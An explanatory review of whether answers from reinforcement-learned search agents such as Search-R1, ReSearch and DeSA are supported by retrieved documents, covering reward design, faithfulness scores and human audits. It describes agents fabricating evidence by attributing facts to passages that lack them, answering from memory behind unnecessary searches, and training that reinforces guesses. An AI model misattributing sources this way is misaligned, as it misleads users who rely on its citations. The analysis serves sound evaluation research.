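# Whether answers of reinforcement-learned search agents are supported by the documents they retrieve

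## How search agents are trained and what it means for an answer to be supported

A search agent is a language model that writes search queries, reads the results and then answers a question, often after several rounds of searching. Language models can also answer without searching, using facts they learned in training, which researchers call parametric knowledge, intrinsic knowledge or memory. This knowledge goes out of date, contains mistakes and gives readers nothing to check. Retrieval is the standard remedy because readers can check the documents, but it works only if the documents support the answer. The usual way of training search agents includes no check that they do.

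Search agents are usually trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more probable. The score is normally an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as typical for search agents. Much of the research on whether answers are supported tests one such agent, Search-R1.

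### The Search-R1 loop and its reward

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 3 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt tells the model to reason first and again whenever it gets new information. It allows the model to search if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, and to answer straight away if it finds that it needs nothing more, so a search is not required. The researchers kept the prompt this simple so that they could see what behavior the training produced by itself.

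One attempt runs like this:

1. The model writes some reasoning and then a query, enclosed in tags that mark a search.
2. The surrounding software halts the model at the closing tag, extracts the query and passes it to a retriever, a program that ranks passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia by how closely they match the query.
3. The software pastes the top three passages into the text, between another pair of tags, and the model carries on writing from there.
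4. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or has used up four actions. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the loop continues.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the reasoning, queries, passages and answer. Jin and colleagues print one in which the agent is asked for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. The agent searched for the perfume and found Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace, found McComb, Mississippi, looked up McComb as well, and answered correctly. The same base model, trained without a search engine, reasoned that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

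The reward is a single comparison between the agent's answer and a reference answer:

reward = EM(predicted answer, reference answer)

EM, or exact match, equals 1 if the two strings agree and 0 if they don't. Implementations clean up the strings before comparing them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, for instance, lowercase both and remove punctuation, articles and extra spaces. Jin and colleagues gave no credit for searching, sound reasoning or even correct use of the tags. They also chose not to train a neural network to grade the attempts, because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward and a grader adds computation and complexity.

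Exact match is unreliable even as a test of correctness. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, give the example of a full sentence naming Barack Obama as the 44th president, which scores 0 against the reference "Barack Obama". In an example from Search-R1, the agent was asked for the title of Weezer's debut album. It retrieved a passage describing the self-titled record, "often referred to as" The Blue Album, repeated this correctly in its reasoning, and answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so the agent's answer scored 0 even though the passage supports it.

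Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a Search-R1 trajectory contains both the model's own reasoning, queries and answer and the Wikipedia passages it retrieved. Training on the whole sequence would also adjust the model's tendency to produce the Wikipedia text, which it didn't write. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the passages, so that only tokens the model wrote count toward the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. With masking, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 exact match over seven test sets, compared with 0.343 without it. The model still reads the masked passages, but the loss contains no term that favors an answer taken from a passage over the same answer taken from memory.

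### The question sets, and how much memory can earn

Search-R1 trained on two question sets, NQ and HotpotQA. These two and two others often come up in work on support. A "hop" is one lookup.

- NQ: Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, collected real Google queries and had annotators mark the answer on a Wikipedia page; one hop is normally enough.
- HotpotQA: Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, gathered 113,000 questions that require combining several Wikipedia documents, and marked the sentences that support each answer.
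- 2WikiMultiHopQA: *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) generated multi-hop questions from Wikipedia and the Wikidata fact database, using templates and logical rules, and recorded the reasoning path for each.
- MuSiQue: Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, chained single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, built so that each step needs the answer to the one before. *ConRAG* (2026) counts 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions in its validation split.

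A control that Jin and colleagues call R1 indicates how often an agent could answer these questions without reading anything. They trained the same models on the same training questions, again by reinforcement learning, but without a search engine. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.297 on NQ, compared with 0.480 for the search agent. The scores without and with search were 0.242 and 0.433 on HotpotQA, 0.273 and 0.382 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 0.083 and 0.196 on MuSiQue. Search improved the score on all four benchmarks, and the relative gain was largest on MuSiQue, whose questions involve the longest chains.

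The control scores show how often a model can earn the reward without searching. They don't measure how often the search agent relies on memory, since an agent that could have answered from memory may still have read the passage. A fairly small model can earn the full reward on roughly three NQ questions in ten without retrieval. Larger models can do so more often. Averaged over all seven test sets, the no-search control score rose from 0.276 at 7 billion parameters to 0.357 at 14 billion. Some questions are also easy to guess. Search-R1's published trajectories include the question "Who is older, Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II?", where a random choice between the two names earns the reward half the time.

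### How training spreads the reward

The arithmetic of one training method shows what happens to such answers. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same question and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group. *ReSearch* (2025) used GRPO to train another search agent from final outcomes, with no worked reasoning for the model to imitate, and Jin and colleagues tried it alongside their default method. Each attempt gets an advantage:

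advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt more probable in future, and a negative one makes them less probable.

Jin and colleagues used groups of five attempts. If three are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a sample standard deviation of about 0.55. Each correct attempt therefore gets 0.4 / 0.55, or about +0.73, and each wrong one gets about −1.10. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures in GRPO depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. The figures here divide the sum of squares by four, one less than the number of attempts, and dividing by five would give +0.82 and −1.22. Either way, all three correct attempts get the same number, even if the agent read the answer in a passage in one, recalled it in another and guessed in the third.

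The method then applies that number to every token the model wrote in the attempt. Wang and colleagues point out that training therefore reinforces a redundant search whenever the model goes on to answer correctly from memory, and penalizes a well-aimed search whenever the model then answers wrongly. If all the attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if one attempt found the decisive document. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls the equal treatment of shortcuts and proper retrieval "positive conflation" and blames it for agents that invent evidence. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism, and distinguishes memory answers given directly from those given after an unnecessary search.

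Training reinforces a lucky guess even more strongly when the question is hard. If only one attempt in five is correct, the mean reward is 0.2, the standard deviation is about 0.45, and the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.79. If that attempt was a guess, training reinforces it more than twice as strongly as it reinforced the careful reading in the earlier group.

Outcome rewards indirectly encourage a model to use the documents it retrieves. Over many questions, guesses are rewarded only as often as they are correct. When the model can't recall the answer but the retrieved passages contain it, attempts that read the passages are rewarded more often, so training favors reading. This is presumably why Search-R1's models searched more as training went on. The incentive weakens on questions where memory or guessing does about as well as reading.

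Jin and colleagues' default method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), has the same problem. PPO replaces the group average with a second network's prediction, at each token, of the attempt's final reward. With the settings in Search-R1, the advantage is essentially the final reward minus that prediction, so it can vary along the trajectory. But the final reward is still 1 for every correct answer, regardless of where the answer came from.

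### Three questions about support

When an agent searches and then answers correctly, there are at least three separate questions about whether the answer was based on the documents. Studies of search agents often treat them as one.

Judging whether the documents support an answer requires only the documents and the answer, not the agent's reasoning. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an intuitive test from earlier work. The documents support a claim if a reader can honestly put "According to this source" in front of it. The claim has to include the question, since "Berlin" alone asserts nothing. Finding the answer string in the passages is a much weaker condition. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024; RAG, or retrieval-augmented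 generation, means answering from retrieved text), a document about Berlin's nightlife contains the word "Berlin" but doesn't establish that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

Support can also be partial. Search-R1 answered "Ronald Ryan" when asked whose death, dramatized in a stage play, helped end the death penalty in Australia. According to the passage extract that Jin and colleagues print, his hanging drew large public protests and led to the end of capital punishment, but the extract doesn't mention a play. Two careful scorers could disagree about whether it supports the answer, depending on how strictly they read the question.

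Another question is whether the reasoning an agent writes after reading the documents is faithful to them. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) counts reasoning as faithful if it validly synthesizes, summarizes or draws deductions from the newly retrieved information. Reasoning is unfaithful if it ignores the passages, contradicts them or makes claims they don't support. What Huang and colleagues call evidence fabrication is one such failure, in which the agent reasons from facts that the retrieved text does not contain. An agent can reason unfaithfully and still give an answer that the documents support, for instance if it misquotes a date that doesn't affect the answer.

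A transcript alone isn't enough to tell whether the answer depended on the documents, because that is a causal question. Someone has to change or remove the passages, let the model answer again and see whether the answer changes. Cheng and colleagues delete the retrieved passages just before the final answer, keep the question, queries and reasoning, and compare the new answer with the old one. But the reasoning they keep may already contain the answer, so deleting the passages may change nothing even when the agent learned the answer from them.

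A document can support an answer that doesn't depend on it. A model that already knows the capital of Germany may answer from memory and cite a document that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. A passage can also lead the model to an answer that the passage doesn't support.

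### One question, four trajectories

An invented example illustrates the differences. The question is "What is the birthplace of the architect of the Corvell Observatory?" and the reference answer is Ghent. One Wikipedia passage names Ines Marrow as the architect, and another states that she was born in Ghent and trained in Antwerp.

In trajectory A, the agent searches for the observatory's architect and finds Marrow's name. It then searches for Marrow's birthplace, finds Ghent, reports both facts correctly and answers "Ghent".

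In trajectory B, the agent searches for "Corvell Observatory" and gets three passages about telescopes and opening hours. It notes that they don't name the architect, recalls that Marrow designed the building and came from Ghent, and answers "Ghent".

In trajectory C, the agent finds the passage naming Marrow. The passage has nothing about where she came from, but the agent writes that, according to the passage, she was a native of Ghent, and answers "Ghent".

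In trajectory D, the agent runs the same two searches as in A and gets the same passages. It mistakes the place of training for the birthplace and answers "Antwerp".

| Trajectory | Reward | Do the documents support the answer? | Does the reasoning report them faithfully? | Did the answer depend on them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads both passages | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if editing "Ghent" in the passage changes the answer |
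| B: useless search, then memory | 1 | No | Disputed: it adds facts, but openly | No |
| C: invented attribution | 1 | No | No | Partly: the architect's name came from a passage |
| D: right passages, wrong answer | 0 | No, they support "Ghent" | No | Yes, "Antwerp" came from a passage |

An agent that already knew Marrow's birthplace could have produced the same text as Trajectory A, even though that trajectory looks ideal. We can only tell whether the agent used the passage by intervening, such as by changing "Ghent" to "Bruges" in the passage and checking whether the answer changes.

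Trajectory B's score for faithful reasoning depends on the rule used. It passes a rule against misreporting, because the agent described the passages accurately and said it was using memory. It fails a rule against any claim missing from the passages, and scores no better than C. This second rule is close to the one Huang and colleagues gave their judge model (a language model that scores other models' output), which had to decide whether the reasoning or the answer depends on facts in the retrieved text. A rate of "fabrication" measured this way can therefore include many claims that the agent recalled from memory and never falsely attributed to the passages.

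In trajectory C, whether the answer depends on the passage is hard to judge because it varies with when the passage is removed. Removing it before the agent reasons about it may keep the agent from arriving at Marrow, which would change the answer. Removing it after the reasoning, while keeping the sentence about Ghent, probably leaves the answer unchanged. One of the published Search-R1 trajectories resembles C. On a question about Jed Hoyer and John William Henry II, the agent wrote that it had "found out" Hoyer's exact date of birth, and then answered correctly. Jin and colleagues list the attempt as a success. The extract they print contains no birth date for Hoyer, but it covers only part of one of the three passages, so the date may have been in the rest. Reviewers have since counted how often Search-R1's correct answers lack support.

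Trajectory D is wrong under any scoring method. If the agent had answered "Ghent, Belgium" instead, it would have passed on support, faithful reasoning and probably dependence, but its exact-match score would still have been 0.

If these four attempts are in a training group with a fifth that runs out of actions before answering, the rewards are again 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. A, B and C each get +0.73, so training reinforces C's false attribution as much as A's reading, unless the reward includes a separate term for support, as some later methods do. D gets −1.10 on every token it wrote, including its two search queries, which were identical to A's.

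## Scoring each reasoning step of Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA

Search-R1's reward does not depend on what the agent writes between the question and the final answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored these intermediate steps for published versions of three search agents: Search-R1, ReSearch and DeSA. They ran the agents on NQ and HotpotQA and checked whether each block of a trajectory follows from the block before it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained DeSA in two stages in *Beyond Outcome Reward*. In the first stage, the agent earns 1 if an accepted answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieved, regardless of its final answer. In the second, it earns the usual exact-match reward.

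DeSA's first training stage rewards the agent for finding the right text, so Xu and colleagues aren't quite right to describe all three agents as trained on outcome rewards. Neither of DeSA's two stages rewards the agent for discussing what it found.

### What each score compares

A scorer compares two blocks of the trajectory and returns 1 if the later block properly follows from the earlier one and 0 otherwise. Higher averages are better.

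| Score | Earlier block | Later block | Scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-Search | Reasoning | The query that follows it | Judge model; entailment model |
| Information-Think | Retrieved passages | The reasoning that follows them | Judge model; a smaller model trained to imitate it |
| Think-Answer | The last block of reasoning | The final answer | Substring match; entailment model |

The 2026 revision of the study uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge model. The entailment model is a ready-made classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. Substring match only checks whether the answer string appears in the reasoning.

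Information-Think is the score relevant to faithful reasoning. Think-Search concerns the agent's planning. For example, an agent passes if it writes that it needs the architect's name and then searches for it. Think-Answer tests whether the agent's conclusion matches what it just wrote.

None of these scores compares the answer with the documents. In principle, one could infer support indirectly, because the passages would support the answer if every reasoning step stuck to them and the answer followed from the reasoning. But both conditions would have to hold strictly and within the same attempt, which two separate averages can't establish.

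### The results on NQ and HotpotQA

In each cell below, the first number is for NQ and the second for HotpotQA. The judge model scored Information-Think and Think-Search, and substring match was used to score Think-Answer. "Base" means training started from the raw language model, and "Instruct" means it started from a version already tuned to follow instructions.

| Agent | Exact match | Information-Think | Think-Search | Think-Answer |
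|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-7B | 0.480 / 0.433 | 0.685 / 0.564 | 0.935 / 0.817 | 0.808 / 0.774 |
| Search-R1-7B, format reward | 0.488 / 0.436 | 0.241 / 0.236 | 0.906 / 0.827 | 0.032 / 0.122 |
| ReSearch-7B-Base | 0.396 / 0.406 | 0.707 / 0.586 | 0.869 / 0.808 | 0.877 / 0.912 |
| ReSearch-7B-Instruct | 0.415 / 0.435 | 0.692 / 0.567 | 0.808 / 0.715 | 0.742 / 0.846 |
| DeSA-3B | 0.375 / 0.352 | 0.182 / 0.081 | 0.705 / 0.361 | 0.452 / 0.688 |
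| DeSA-7B | 0.468 / 0.424 | 0.255 / 0.160 | 0.627 / 0.256 | 0.575 / 0.402 |

Search-R1 fails Information-Think on about three steps in ten on NQ and more than four in ten on HotpotQA. ReSearch fails about as often. A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its Information-Think score. DeSA-7B answers nearly as many questions correctly as Search-R1 but fails about three steps in four on NQ and five in six on HotpotQA.

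Xu and colleagues report Think-Search faithfulness scores of 0.256 for DeSA-7B and 0.361 for DeSA-3B on HotpotQA, which contradicts their statement that every agent they tested scores high on this measure.

DeSA's low scores are odd because it is good at finding documents. Wang and colleagues measured how often the retrieved text contained an accepted answer across seven question sets. The share was 64.5% for the 3-billion-parameter DeSA and 59.5% for an agent trained from the same model on exact match alone. This is a string match, so some of those passages will mention the answer without supporting it. Yet DeSA-3B has the lowest Information-Think scores in the table, so an agent can evidently get better at retrieving passages and still write little about them. Someone who compared only DeSA's documents with its answers might rate it much more highly.

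Xu and colleagues give Search-R1 an Information-Think score of 0.349 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a large drop from its 0.614 on HotpotQA and 0.762 on NQ in the same set of results. The agent's scores of 0.564 on HotpotQA and 0.685 on NQ come from a different set, so they should not be compared with the 0.349.

The first version of the study, from 2025, reported a HotpotQA score of 0.673 for this agent, which has also scored 0.564 and 0.614 on the same question set. The change of judge from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 may explain part of this spread. With scores varying this much, the gap of 0.022 between ReSearch-7B-Base and Search-R1 is too small to mean much. The gap between either of them and DeSA is several times larger than the spread.

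### The agent that stopped discussing its documents

The second row of the table is a version of Search-R1 from Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They added a format reward, which depends on whether the trajectory uses the tags correctly and follows the expected pattern of reasoning, search and passages. For the 7-billion-parameter model they gave it a weight of 0.4, so an attempt earns one of four amounts:

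| | Format correct | Format incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 1 | 0.6 |
| Answer wrong | 0.4 | 0 |

They rewarded correct formatting because a model that gets the search tags wrong can't search, and raw language models often get them wrong. With the default training method, the format reward raised the average exact match of the raw 3-billion-parameter model from 0.303 to 0.389. The 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 0.431 to 0.434.

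On NQ, this 7-billion-parameter version is slightly more accurate than the original, at 0.488 against 0.480. But its Information-Think score falls from 0.685 to 0.241, and its Think-Answer score from 0.808 to 0.032. The pattern is the same on HotpotQA, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal it.

Xu and colleagues read some of the trajectories and found that, after receiving passages, the agent often wrote nothing about them and went straight to stating what it would look up next. It also tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer. In one case, the agent wrote only that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics as its last reasoning step. It then answered Wilhelm Röntgen, which is correct.

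Nothing the agent wrote there is false. The answer fails Think-Answer because "Röntgen" doesn't appear in the reasoning, and reasoning of this kind fails Information-Think because it doesn't mention the passages. Neither score can show whether the agent took the name from a passage without commenting on it or already knew it.

The format reward may have this effect because it checks the tags and their order but not the content between them. An empty remark in the reasoning block scores as high as a careful summary, and an agent that keeps to the format gets 0.4 even when its answer is wrong. This explanation is plausible but not conclusive, since the original reward gives no credit for discussing passages either, yet the agent trained on it discusses them fairly often. The comparison also rests on one trained model of each kind, and two training runs can differ by chance.

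Think-Search scores barely changed, at 0.906 on NQ and 0.827 on HotpotQA. An agent passes this check whenever it states what information it needs and then searches for it, even if it never mentions the results. A high Think-Search score is therefore not evidence that an agent reads what it retrieves.

### What can make a step fail Information-Think

Search-R1 scores 0.564 on HotpotQA, which means that 44% of its scored steps failed. The scorer gives a step 0 if its reasoning ignores the retrieved passages, contradicts them or adds to them, so a failed step does not necessarily contain a false statement. The format-reward agent shows how much the score can drop just because the reasoning doesn't mention the passages.

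A step can also score poorly because of its formatting. In the 2025 version of the study, Search-R1 agents built on instruction-tuned models generally scored lower than those built on base models, which Xu and colleagues attributed to the agents often breaking the tag template. A scoring program that uses tags to find the reasoning will give such an agent a lower score however good the reasoning is.

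A different problem is that the judge is prompted to check only whether the reasoning "considers the retrieved information", which is a much weaker test than the definition. In the Corvell Observatory example, the agent turned to memory in trajectory B, invented an attribution in C and misread a passage in D. It considered the passages in all three, so a judge that took the prompt literally would pass them, along with the careful reading in A. They would all pass Think-Answer too, since each answer appears in the reasoning before it.

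It's unclear how literally the judge applies the prompt, but one example from Xu and colleagues suggests a stricter reading. The question is "What was Louisa Goldman's husbands title?" The agent retrieved a passage about the banker Walter E. Sachs, which names his parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. It then wrote that the results were mostly about Walter Sachs and contained no information about Louisa Goldman's husband and his title. It repeated the search and answered "partner".

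The study presents this as unfaithful reasoning because the passage already contained the information needed, but that is only partly true. The passage identifies the husband, so the agent was wrong to say it had nothing about him. However, the passage gives no title for Samuel Sachs. The only partner it mentions is Walter, Louisa's son, so the answer may well give the father his son's title. The agent did consider the passage in the ordinary sense of the word, so this step should have passed under the prompt's literal wording.

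The judge also receives only a small part of the trajectory, one set of passages and the reasoning that comes right after it. Suppose an agent finds the architect's name in its first search and her birthplace in its second, then writes a sentence that combines the two. The second set of passages supports only half of that sentence, so a strict judge could mark it as unsupported even though the first search supports the other half. Multi-hop questions call for such sentences more often, which might explain some of the drop from NQ to HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

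Information-Think excludes attempts with no search, because they have no passages to compare with the reasoning. An agent therefore does not lower its score by answering from memory.

### Whether the failures belong to correct answers

Xu and colleagues conclude that these agents often reason unfaithfully even when they reach the correct answer. But their averages combine correct and wrong attempts. Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters if we assume that every attempt on NQ contains exactly one scored reasoning step.

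Search-R1 gets 48.0% of the questions right and 52.0% wrong, and 31.5% of its reasoning steps fail. All of the failed steps could come from attempts that ended in a wrong answer, in which case the reasoning behind every correct answer would be faithful. But the published averages are also compatible with most of the failed steps coming from attempts that ended in a correct answer.

The numbers are more informative for DeSA-7B, which gets 46.8% of the questions right although only 25.5% of its steps pass. If each attempt had exactly one step, and every passing step led to a correct answer, 21.3% of all attempts, or nearly half of the correct ones, would still reach a correct answer after a failed step. This is only an illustration, because real attempts can contain several searches or none. It suggests that the conclusion is better supported for DeSA than for Search-R1, the agent that most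 of the later research examines.

### What Think-Answer leaves out

Think-Answer is meant to measure whether the answer is supported by the knowledge gathered over the whole trajectory, but it compares the answer only with the last block of reasoning. If that block contains an invented fact and the answer repeats it, the answer still passes.

Substring match is also lenient when the reasoning names both candidate answers. For the Search-R1 question of whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older, any reasoning that compares the two men will contain both names, so either answer passes, even one that contradicts the reasoning. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the match can also fail an answer that does follow from the reasoning, because it can miss a paraphrase or a valid inference.

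The score is still good at detecting answers that don't follow from the reasoning. In a second printed example, Search-R1 was asked which genre Wim Schuhmacher is associated with. It retrieved passages on real-time computing and real time in the media, wrote that "the right genre combination is parapsychology", and answered "reality television". That answer has no connection with the reasoning before it, and it correctly fails the string match.

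### How far the scorers agree with people and with each other

One of the study's researchers labeled 100 examples by hand to check the Information-Think scorers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge used for the main results, gave the same label as the researcher on 87 examples, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 85, and the smaller model trained to imitate the judge on 91.

Xu and colleagues built that smaller model to score their own agent, VERITAS-R1, during training, because Claude was too slow and expensive. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples from Search-R1 trajectories and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 24,000 of them. On the remaining 3,000, the model matched Claude's labels 89.9% of the time, close to the 92.0% rate at which Claude matched its own earlier labels. Claude doesn't always match itself because its output varies between runs, even on settings meant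 to prevent that.

The imitation scored 91 against 85 for the model it learned from, a difference of six examples out of 100 that could easily be chance. It would be odd if the imitation were really better. With a single annotator, the check also can't show how often two careful people would disagree. And if the annotator worked from the same loose question about whether the reasoning "considers" the passages, good agreement shows that the judge applies that question as a person would, but not that the question measures faithfulness.

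With an error rate of 13%, an agent's average score could also be off by more than ten points if the errors mostly ran in one direction. On HotpotQA, the choice of scorer changes the ranking. ReSearch-7B-Base scores higher than Search-R1 with the judge (0.586 to 0.564) but lower with the smaller model (0.565 to 0.575). DeSA-7B scores far below both, at 0.160 with one scorer and 0.205 with the other.

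The gap between the two Think-Answer scorers is much larger. For Search-R1 on NQ, substring match gives 0.808 and the entailment model gives 0.583, and they agree on 75.6% of answers. These figures imply that in about 23% of cases the answer string appears in the reasoning but the entailment model classifies the answer as unsupported, while the reverse happens in about 1%. Xu and colleagues examined such disagreements and attributed them to the entailment model, which was trained to compare full statements and often rejects a bare name or date that fits the reasoning. They therefore chose substring match as the standard scorer.

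Excessive strictness about short answers doesn't explain the results for DeSA-3B, which the entailment model scores higher than substring match does. On NQ, the entailment score is 0.726 and the substring score is 0.452. In roughly 40% of cases, the entailment model accepted an answer whose text doesn't appear in the reasoning, though some of these may be fair paraphrases.

### Why 94.7% agreement can be nearly worthless

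Raw agreement can mislead when almost every label is the same. Two scorers that each said yes 97% of the time, at random, would agree on about 94% of cases without examining anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's kappa on the 100 hand-labeled examples is 0.739. The agreement expected by chance is about 0.50, so correcting for it lowers the raw 87% agreement only a little, and the result is respectable.

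For Think-Search, by contrast, the judge and the entailment model agree on 94.7% of Search-R1's queries on NQ, but the study reports a kappa of only 0.058. The table shows three ways two scorers could agree on 94.7% of 2,000 queries.

| Case | Both yes | Only the judge says yes | Only the entailment model says yes | Both no | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels evenly split | 947 | 53 | 53 | 947 | 0.500 | 0.89 |
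| Judge says yes to 93.5%, entailment model to 95.1% | 1,833 | 37 | 69 | 61 | 0.892 | 0.51 |
| Both say yes to 97.1% | 1,889 | 53 | 53 | 5 | 0.944 | 0.06 |

In the last case, the judge rejects 58 queries, and the entailment model rejects only 5 of those. The scorers agree because both accept nearly every query, so the 94.7% agreement is almost no evidence that either can identify a bad one.

Xu and colleagues attribute their low kappas to unbalanced labels, which can have that effect, but some of their printed numbers are inconsistent. Their Think-Search scores for Search-R1 on NQ are 0.935 and 0.951, which give a kappa of about 0.51. The printed kappa is 0.058, which would require both scorers to give a yes about 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, the printed kappa for Search-R1 is 0.133, while the printed scores and agreement imply about 0.49. For DeSA-7B on NQ, however, the printed kappa of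 0.745 matches the formula exactly. Perhaps some of the kappas come from a different sample of queries. If the scores are right and the kappas wrong, the two scorers agree moderately well on Search-R1's queries.

DeSA-3B on HotpotQA has a similar kappa, 0.048, but for a different reason. The judge passes 36.1% of its queries and the entailment model passes 63.6%, so pass and fail labels are both common, but the two scorers disagree on slightly more than half of the queries. Xu and colleagues still recommend the entailment model as the automatic scorer for Think-Search, citing its high agreement with the judge. Replacing the judge with the entailment model would change the Think-Search score by less than two points for Search-R1 on NQ, but would raise it from 0.361 to 0.636 for DeSA-3B on HotpotQA.

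## Human review of Search-R1's correct answers

Xu and colleagues' step scores in *Beyond Correctness* average over correct and wrong attempts, and none of them compares the final answer with the documents. While testing their own agent, Search-G1, Cheng and colleagues had people check for answers that were correct but unsupported. They collected answers that matched the reference after at least one search, and asked annotators whether the retrieved text supported each one.

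### How the annotators judged an answer

Three people labeled each answer independently, on a three-point scale.

| Label | Score | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 2 | The text states every fact the answer needs, or clearly entails it through a short and complete chain of reasoning |
| Partially supported | 1 | The text supports part of the answer, covers only some of the hops, or is relevant but doesn't entail the answer |
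| Unsupported | 0 | The text is irrelevant, contradicts the answer, or has too little information to support it |

Each answer got the label that most of the three annotators chose, and a fourth, senior annotator decided when all three disagreed. The study's list of released materials includes "blinded outputs", so the annotators presumably didn't know which agent had written an answer. That matters because the researchers had built one of the agents.

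Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.79 before the fourth annotator became involved. Krippendorff's alpha, which treats a disagreement between "fully supported" and "unsupported" as worse than one between neighboring labels, was 0.81. Both values indicate that the annotators applied the rules consistently. However, the rules do not clearly separate partial support from no support, because a relevant passage that falls short of establishing the answer fits both the description of partial support and "too little information to support it".

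In the Corvell Observatory example, the annotators would not see trajectory D, because its answer is wrong. Trajectory A would get the top label, because its two passages name the architect and her birthplace. Trajectory B would count as unsupported, because it retrieved only passages about telescopes and opening hours. Trajectory C would probably count as partially supported, since one passage covers the first hop, even though the agent invented the source for "Ghent". The unsupported rate therefore leaves out some answers whose decisive fact appears nowhere in the documents. If support means that the documents state or entail the answer, only answers with the top label are supported.

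### Results for six agents

Cheng and colleagues sampled 180 correct answers from each of six agents, all based on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, using only answers the agent gave after searching. "Prompted search" is the model with a search tool and instructions but no further training. Search-E1 combines reinforcement learning with a stage in which the model learns from its own earlier attempts. For the "GPT-5 judge" agent, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored how well the evidence supported each training attempt. Search-G1's reward includes an estimate of how much the answer relies on the retrieved text, and the table also includes a variant trained without that part of the reward.

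| Agent | Fully supported | Partially supported | Unsupported | Rough 95% interval for unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted search | 40.0% | 38.9% | 21.1% | 15–27% |
| Search-G1 without the reliance reward | 45.0% | 36.7% | 18.3% | 13–24% |
| Search-R1 | 47.2% | 35.6% | 17.2% | 12–23% |
| Search-E1 | 56.1% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 7–17% |
| GPT-5 judge | 67.8% | 23.9% | 8.3% | 4–12% |
| Search-G1 | 73.3% | 21.7% | 5.0% | 2–8% |

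For Search-R1, these percentages correspond to 85 fully supported answers, 64 partially supported and 31 unsupported. About one correct answer in six was therefore unsupported by the text that the agent retrieved. If only full support counts, 95 of the 180 answers (53%) fall short. Whether partial support counts changes the result for Search-R1 by far more than any difference between Search-R1 and the untrained model.

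Cheng and colleagues don't name the question set behind these pools. A separate comparison in the same study uses NQ, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the pools could come from any of them or from a mixture. The omission matters because a two-hop question offers an extra way to end up with partial support. Partial support is more common for Search-R1 in this pool (36%) than among its correct searched answers on NQ (25%, from the second audit below). A high share of multi-hop questions in the pool could explain the difference, but that is only a guess.

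### Whether training changed the rate

The intervals in the table come from the usual approximation for a proportion p in a sample of n:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives an unsupported rate of 0.172 ± 0.055 for Search-R1 and 0.211 ± 0.060 for prompted search. The two ranges mostly overlap, but two rates can differ even when their ranges overlap, so an interval for the difference is more informative. Search-R1's unsupported rate is 3.9 percentage points lower, with an interval from 12 points lower to 4 points higher. Its share of fully supported answers is 7.2 points higher, with an interval from 3 points lower to 17 points higher.

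The audit found no sign that outcome training made support worse, but it doesn't firmly show that training made it better. Samples of 180 are too small to establish a difference of this size. Detecting a true gap of four points with 80% probability would take roughly 1,600 answers from each agent. The gaps between Search-R1 and the agents trained with a support-related reward are clearer. The GPT-5 judge agent's unsupported rate is 8.9 points lower than Search-R1's (interval about 2 to 16 points), and Search-G1's is 12.2 points lower (about 6 to 19).

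After outcome training, the model still gave unsupported answers at a sizable rate, 17.2%. The way outcome rewards are calculated explains how training could reinforce such answers. But as far as the sample shows, the same model gave them at least as often before any reinforcement learning, so the 17.2% is not evidence that the rewards made them more common.

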